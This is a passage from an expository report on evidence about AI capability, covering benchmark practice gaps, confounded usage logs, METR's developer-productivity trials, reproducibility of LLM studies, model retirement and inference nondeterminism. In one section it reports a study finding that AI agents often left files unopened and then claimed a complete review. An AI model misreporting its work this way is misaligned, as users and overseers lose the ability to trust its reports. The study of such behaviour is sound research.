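Equal preparation removed the gap between newer and older models, but this alone does not prove that practice had caused it. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues therefore tried to produce the gap. Using only older models, they trained a copy of each on the practice material. The copies then led the originals by 9 points on MMLU and 22 on GSM8K, slightly more than newer models had led older ones. After both groups received the full preparation, the lead fell to 0.6 points on each benchmark.

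The copies and originals differed only in the extra training, so that training must have caused the difference in their scores. The experiment shows that practice can produce a gap of the right size, and that equal preparation removes such a gap. Something else could still have produced the gap between the actual newer and older models, though that would be quite a coincidence. Attributing that gap to practice requires further assumptions, which the researchers set out separately.

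LeakScale, which gave two adapters the answers to different halves of a test, uses the same logic. In all such experiments, a result from one pair of models may be partly due to chance, since training the same model twice with the data in a different order gives different weights. Testing the pair on thousands of questions doesn't reduce this variation, because every question goes to the same two models. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues reduce the problem by using many pairs, which is practical when the treatment is a short period of extra training but much less so when each model has to be trained from the beginning. Even a clean result holds only for the models in the experiment, and applying it to a closed model requires a further inference.

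### Learning from usage logs

Companies that run AI services have far more data than any experimenter. Their logs record which model a customer chose and how the customer rated the answer. But these logs are confounded. In *The Partial Testimony of Logs*, Jin and Syrgkanis (2026) give the example of readers who like concise summaries, who may both choose a model known for its brevity and rate its summaries more highly. The model's average rating then partly reflects who uses it.

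Jin and Syrgkanis want to estimate

μ(a) = E[Y(do(A = a))],

the average rating if everyone received answers from model a. The "do" means that someone sets the model to a, regardless of what the user would have chosen. The ordinary average for people who chose model a can be very different.

They show that a small randomised experiment can provide the answer if the researcher can also rerun the models.

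1. For a small share of requests, choose the model at random and record the user's rating.
2. From these ratings, learn a scoring rule that predicts the average rating for a given answer to a given request.
3. Run every candidate model on a set of stored requests.
4. Apply the scoring rule to the new answers and average the results for each model.

Randomisation prevents people's preferences for particular models from skewing the scoring rule. The rerun shows what each model would have answered, including for requests that originally went to another model. Neither step needs the logs, which can make the estimates more precise but can't replace an experiment, however large they are.

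The researchers tried six ways of combining the data. In one test, they had 20 models summarise 48 news articles and tried to recommend the best model for each article. They measured regret, the rating lost by not choosing the best model, on a scale from 0 to 1. With 20 randomised ratings and 2,000 log entries, using the randomised ratings alone gave a regret of 0.0170, while the best method that used the logs gave 0.0128. With 200 randomised ratings, using them alone did slightly better, at 0.0121 against 0.0128.

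Using only the logs also worked fairly well, ranking second of the six methods on average. So confounding doesn't always lead to bad recommendations. But Jin and Syrgkanis simulated the users and their choices, and an AI model graded the summaries. How badly real logs mislead depends on how strongly real users' tastes and tasks influence their choice of model, and this test can't measure that influence.

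The method also assumes that each answer depends only on the stored request and the model's own randomness. This is reasonable for a one-off summary but fails for a long conversation, where the user's reaction to the first answer affects the second request. Most work with AI agents is like this. The rerun must also use the same system that customers would get.

### Randomising people

A trial with real users doesn't have to simulate their reactions. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes one that METR ran with software developers between February and June 2025. Sixteen developers listed 246 real tasks in large projects they had worked on for five years on average. They estimated how long each task would take with and without AI, and then a simulated coin toss determined whether they could use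 AI for it.

Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. The developers had expected AI to cut the time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut the time by 20%. Experts in economics had predicted a 39% reduction, and experts in machine learning had predicted 38%.

The raw averages differed by even more, 34%. By chance, slightly harder tasks had ended up in the AI group, and Becker and colleagues corrected for this using the time estimates developers had made before the tasks were randomly assigned. Randomisation prevents developers from steering hard tasks towards AI, but it can't guarantee that 246 tasks will be split evenly by difficulty.

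The treatment in this trial was permission to use any AI tools the developers liked. Most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, but developers used no AI in about 16% of the AI-allowed tasks with labelled screen recordings. The 19% slowdown is therefore the effect of giving these developers access to the AI tools of early 2025. It doesn't isolate the effect of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, or of AI in general. Becker and colleagues found evidence that the developers' familiarity with their projects and the projects' size contributed to the slowdown, so novices or people starting a new program might have benefited.

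### When the tools improve

The trial's result can be correct for early 2025 and still be a poor guide to later tools, as Becker and colleagues warned when they published it. In August 2025, METR began a new trial with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) report the results in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*.

| Developers | Change in time when AI was allowed | Confidence interval |
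|---|---|---|
| First trial, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

The change from +19% to −18% can't be confidently attributed to better tools, because METR did not randomise developers between early and late 2025. Only ten of the original developers came back, they worked on different tasks, and METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. The two confidence intervals also overlap.

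Better tools also made the second trial less reliable by affecting who took part and which tasks they submitted. More developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI, and 30% to 50% of those who did take part told METR they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One developer avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and twenty without, so the data left out tasks that could each have shown a time saving of 90%.

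The coin toss can't correct for this, because it applies only to the tasks that developers submit. The trial can still give a fair estimate for those tasks, but they are increasingly the ones on which AI helps least. After the coin toss, some developers were less likely to finish a task if they had to do it without AI, and one finished none of their no-AI tasks. Developers who did other work while an agent ran also found it hard to say how long a task had taken.

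METR believes that the true time savings were probably larger than its estimates, and that AI was speeding developers up more by early 2026 than a year before. It calls its data very weak evidence for the size of that increase, which seems right. The trial makes it less likely that AI was still slowing these developers down, but it doesn't show whether any benefit was small or very large.

Even if everyone cooperates, new tools come out during a long trial, so "AI allowed" means something different in the last month than in the first. If the coin tosses continue throughout, every month has its own comparison group and the overall average is still a valid causal estimate. But it averages the effects of a series of tools, and by the end nobody may be using the early ones. Recording the tool and model used for each task would help readers interpret the result, but comparing tasks by the tool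 that developers chose would bring the confounding back.

One solution is to randomly assign people to specific models. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants each did eight hours of active work on the same task, speeding up a model-training script. METR randomly assigned them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 reached the other group's eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

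This design removes two of the earlier problems: participants can't withhold tasks, and nobody has to work without AI. But it covers only one task, which may suit Fable 5 unusually well. It also estimates what a newer model adds to an older one, rather than what AI adds to unaided work. And since Fable 5 comes with filters and a fallback model, the treatment is the whole service as it ran during the study, rather than the model alone.

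Asking people how much AI helps them costs much less than running a trial. In a survey published in May, METR (2026) found that respondents thought AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026. Developers in the first trial thought AI had saved them time when it had slowed them down, which is a reason to distrust the size of such figures. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of any group surveyed, perhaps because they knew about that trial.

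Whole companies are even harder to study, because there is no copy of the company working without AI to compare them with. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave METR extensive access to judge how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Researchers at both organisations remained very uncertain, and much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers move faster, so outsiders can't examine the competing explanations.

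## Can a published result be reproduced later?

Someone checking a published result can recompute it from the answers the researchers saved, rerun the same model on the same test, or test the same claim on a different model.

Recomputing the scores catches mistakes in grading and arithmetic but can't show that the original run was lucky. Rerunning the model can, and it also exposes any step the paper leaves out. Testing another model shows whether the finding holds more widely. If the second model gives a different result, the paper's result for the first may still be correct.

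| Check | If the provider changes the model | If the provider withdraws the model |
|---|---|---|
| Recompute from saved answers | Still possible | Still possible |
| Rerun the same model | The test still runs, but a different score may be due to the change | Impossible for outsiders unless the provider reopens access |
| Test the claim on another model | Still possible | Still possible |

Statistical monitoring can sometimes detect that a hosted model has changed, but it can't bring the old version back.

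### Recomputing from saved answers

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked AI agents to review collections of files and compared their reports with the files they had opened. In 67.9% of runs, the agent left at least one file unopened. 80.4% of the reports from those runs were misleading, because they either claimed a complete review or did not mention the unopened files.

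A program used the saved transcripts to identify which files each agent had opened, and another AI model, Claude Opus 4.8, judged the wording of the reports. Because the researchers had saved all of the judge's inputs, they were able to run it eight times on all 774 incomplete runs. It gave the same verdict every time for 91.1% of them, and the overall rates changed by less than one percentage point.

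This shows that the judge is consistent, though it could be making the same mistakes each time. The judge is also a hosted model, so if Anthropic withdrew the model, nobody outside the company could repeat the grading. They could still repeat the file counts, which require only the transcripts and a program.

Recomputing a result also depends on what researchers share. Smyth and colleagues have not published their test files, since future models could train on the faults planted in them, but they plan to give vetted researchers access. Akimitsu published the analysis code and result tables for *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), a study of 38 models on an economics exam, but withheld the 60 problems. Readers can check the analysis but must request the problems to check the grading.

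### Attempts to rerun published studies

In *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering*, Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues (2025) tried to rerun studies from two leading software-engineering conferences held in 2024. They started with 85 papers reporting experiments with language models, 69 of which used OpenAI's models. Of those 69, 18 seemed to come with complete code and data, but they could run only five.

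The researchers repeated each of the five studies up to 30 times. They counted an original figure as reproduced if it fell inside a 95% interval calculated from the new results. By this standard, they partly reproduced two studies and fully reproduced none.

| Task in the original study | Result of the reruns |
|---|---|
| Translating programs into other languages | The original success rate from Python was 79.9%; the reruns gave about 46% to 55% |
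| Summarising code | No figure matched, and the proposed method now did worse than the baseline in two of three languages |
| Writing search patterns from descriptions | 5 of 26 figures matched |
| Finding security flaws in C and C++ code | About two-thirds of the figures matched |
| Interpreting software logs | 25 of 32 figures matched, and most of the others were close |

The mismatches don't show how much OpenAI's models had changed. The translation paper, for example, named GPT-4 without giving a version, so Angermeir and colleagues had to choose one. They also had to rebuild the software that ran the translated programs. Either step could have contributed to the drop.

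A repeat result that matches the original can also be weak evidence. In the security study, one measure of accuracy ranged from 50% to 82% over 30 repetitions with the same prompt, so almost any plausible original figure would have matched.

An old score may not be a lower bound on what newer models can do. Angermeir and colleagues found that a proposed method for summarizing code scored lower in two languages with what was possibly a newer version of GPT-3.5.

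Most of the obstacles were unrelated to AI. Six of the 18 studies had missing files, and six did not specify compatible versions of the software they depended on. Model retirement, the only obstacle specific to commercial models, affected at least four studies. Cost was a minor problem, as 30 repetitions cost about $30 to $40 for each of four studies. Sharing complete, working code would therefore have helped more than any action OpenAI could have taken.

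Conferences try to encourage reproducibility by awarding badges to papers with reusable materials. A year later, about half the badged papers in the sample no longer met the badge's requirements. *Large Language Models for Software Engineering* (2025), a review of 640 papers, also found that a badge does not reliably indicate that a study can be run later. Five studies from one field are far too few to estimate how often AI research in general can be reproduced.

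### What happens when a company retires a model

Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 on 5 January 2026, less than two years after its release. According to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, paying users of its chat app can still use the model, and researchers can apply for API access, which Anthropic intends to grant liberally. It has not promised the same for its other models, because the cost of keeping models available grows roughly in proportion to their number.

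Anthropic has promised to preserve the weights of every model it releases publicly for at least as long as the company exists. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, points out that this time limit is a weakness and suggests arranging for someone else to take over the weights if the company closes.

Preserving a retired model's weights keeps it possible to rerun a study that used the model, but it doesn't entitle outside researchers to a rerun. They still depend on Anthropic to load the weights and grant access. A rerun with only the weights could test what the model can do, but to reproduce the performance customers got, Anthropic would also need the old system prompt, filters and serving software.

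Researchers can keep part of a study reproducible by including an open-weight model and saving a copy of its weights. Later readers can then rerun that model to check that the test still works as described, although its results can't replace those of the closed model. Half of the 85 software-engineering papers included no open-weight model for comparison.

### Why the same weights can give different answers

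Someone who has kept a model's weights may still not get the same text from them twice. Computers store each number in the model's calculation with a limited number of digits, so they round after every addition, and the order of the additions can affect the total.

Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it gets 1,004, which it rounds to 1,000. Adding the other 4 gives 1,000 again. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 8, and adding 1,000 gives 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010.

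A popular explanation for varying answers is that a graphics processor has many cores working in parallel, which finish in an unpredictable order. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from September 2025, shows that this is mostly wrong for text generation. Multiplying the same two tables of numbers 1,000 times on one graphics processor gives exactly the same result every time. The usual software fixes the order of the additions, but it chooses a different order for different batch sizes. (A batch is a group of requests that the server processes together.)

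If a processor with four cores receives four requests at once, each core can add up the numbers for one request from beginning to end. If only one request arrives, three cores would be idle, so the software splits the sum into four parts and then adds the partial sums. The two methods may give totals that differ in their last digits. Customers can't control how many other people are using the service, so the variation is random to them.

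These differences usually have no visible effect, but they can decide which of two nearly tied tokens ranks first. The rest of the answer can then differ, as it did in the two runs on the Django problem that split at the 94th token.

Thinking Machines Lab sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to the open-weight model Qwen3-235B at temperature zero. It got 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. They diverged at the 103rd, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

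The laboratory then changed the software to add numbers in the same order for every batch size, and all 1,000 answers became identical.

The remedy makes the model slower. In a separate test, a smaller model took 26 seconds to produce 1,000 short answers with the ordinary software. It took 55 seconds with the first version of the new software and 42 seconds after an improvement, still about 60% longer than with the ordinary software. Thinking Machines Lab had done little to optimise the code, so these figures probably overstate the necessary slowdown. The developers of SGLang, a widely used program for running models, adopted the approach the same month, according to LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025).

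Even with the same weights, a different graphics processor or software version can change the results. Anyone who wants identical text years later has to keep the software as well as the weights, and find the same kind of hardware.

Most capability claims don't require identical text, because an average over many runs can be reproducible even if no two answers are the same. A deterministic run can also be falsely reassuring, because it repeats the same lucky or unlucky answer every time, though a slight rewording of the prompt might change it. Determinism is most useful for finding bugs and for experiments on a model's internals, where it rules out numerical noise as the reason two outputs differ.

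### Three recent approaches

In *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents*, Alisch, Murthy and colleagues (2026) created a social network of 50 AI agents and ran it ten times from the same starting point. Before the first run, they recorded hashes of the weights and the serving software so that every run used exactly the same files. They chose an open-weight model for this reason, since a commercial API identifies a model only by name. If the provider had updated the model between runs, they could not have attributed differences between the runs to chance.

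The researchers did not fix the random numbers used to choose tokens, because they wanted to see which findings held despite random variation. In all ten runs, the agents talked widely at first and then settled into a few lasting pairs, and 32 of 37 measures of the network and the agents' behaviour were stable. Some of the same pairs formed in several runs, more often than expected by chance.

That last finding did not hold for another model. In ten runs with Llama 4 Scout, 11 pairs formed in three or more runs, fewer than the roughly 21 expected by chance.

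Outsiders can't easily rerun the experiment because the company behind it has not released the software that runs the social network and shares the analysis scripts only on request. Using the same fixed weights made the ten runs comparable with one another, but an outside team would have to rebuild the rest of the setup.

Smyth and colleagues wanted to test commercial agents as people use them, so they could not pin the weights of most of their models. They recorded the model name, software version and date of every run, and ran each model 20 times on each task. For two open-weight models accessed through OpenRouter, they fixed the provider for each run so that OpenRouter could not switch partway through.

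DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3.8-27B were each tested on two providers, with 50 runs on each provider. DeepSeek-V4-Flash missed 61% of the planted faults on Baidu's service and 42% on Novita's. Qwen3.8-27B missed 42% on Alibaba's service and 38% on Novita's. The DeepSeek gap is somewhat less certain than it looks, because several faults came from the same run. But a study that used only one provider could have reported either figure as the model's own, and a study that let OpenRouter switch freely between providers would have mixed the two in unknown proportions. Even if a study fixes the provider, the provider can still change its system between runs.

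In the economics exam, Akimitsu studied the service as it was available on the test dates. The experiment measured how much an irrelevant passage in a problem lowers a model's accuracy. Each model answered every problem five times with the passage and five times without it, and the passage lowered accuracy by 12.3 percentage points on average.

Akimitsu is right to accept that the accuracy figures apply only to the period of the test, but goes too far in arguing that the estimated effect does not depend on it. Testing both versions in the same period prevents a change in the service from looking like an effect of the passage, as long as the change affects both versions equally. But an updated model may be more or less easily distracted. The effect ranged from a gain of 0.2 points for one model to a loss of 27.3 for another, so it clearly depends on the model. Since 37 of the 38 models did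 worse with the passage, its direction is likely to hold for similar models, but its size may not.

Akimitsu also found that the settings reported in a paper may not be the ones the model used. Akimitsu tried to pin each model to a named provider, but OpenRouter could not match the names, so the study excluded providers with low output limits instead. Every request set the temperature to zero, but some models ignored this without reporting an error. When Akimitsu sent GPT-5.5 a temperature of 1.5, which the model does not support, it still returned a normal answer.

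Pinning a model's weights by digest (a hash of the weight files) suits claims about capability or cause, because both sides of the comparison must use the same weights. For a company choosing a service, a dated test of that service is more useful, because a preserved copy may behave differently from the service it would buy.

### What a paper should record

Baltes, Angermeir and colleagues (2025), in *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models*, recommend reporting the model's version and settings, the prompts and software around it, and logs of each session. They also recommend including an open model for comparison. For the four kinds of evidence about capability, a paper should record at least the following:

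- For a benchmark score: the benchmark's version, any questions left out, the prompts, the scaffold and its version, the limits on time and memory, the number of runs, the scoring rules, the version of any AI grader, and every answer with its mark.
- For a test through a hosted API: the exact model name, the provider and any gateway, the date and time of each request, the settings sent and whether the API applied them, and the raw responses, including refusals and the name of the model that answered.
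- For a test with special access: the checkpoint and whether it matches the released model, which filters were on, what the evaluators could see and change, how many days they had, and any requests the company refused.
- For an experiment on downloaded weights: digests of the weights and serving software, the hardware, the numerical precision, the sampling settings and random seeds, and, if the researchers trained the model further, the data, the code and the number of training runs.
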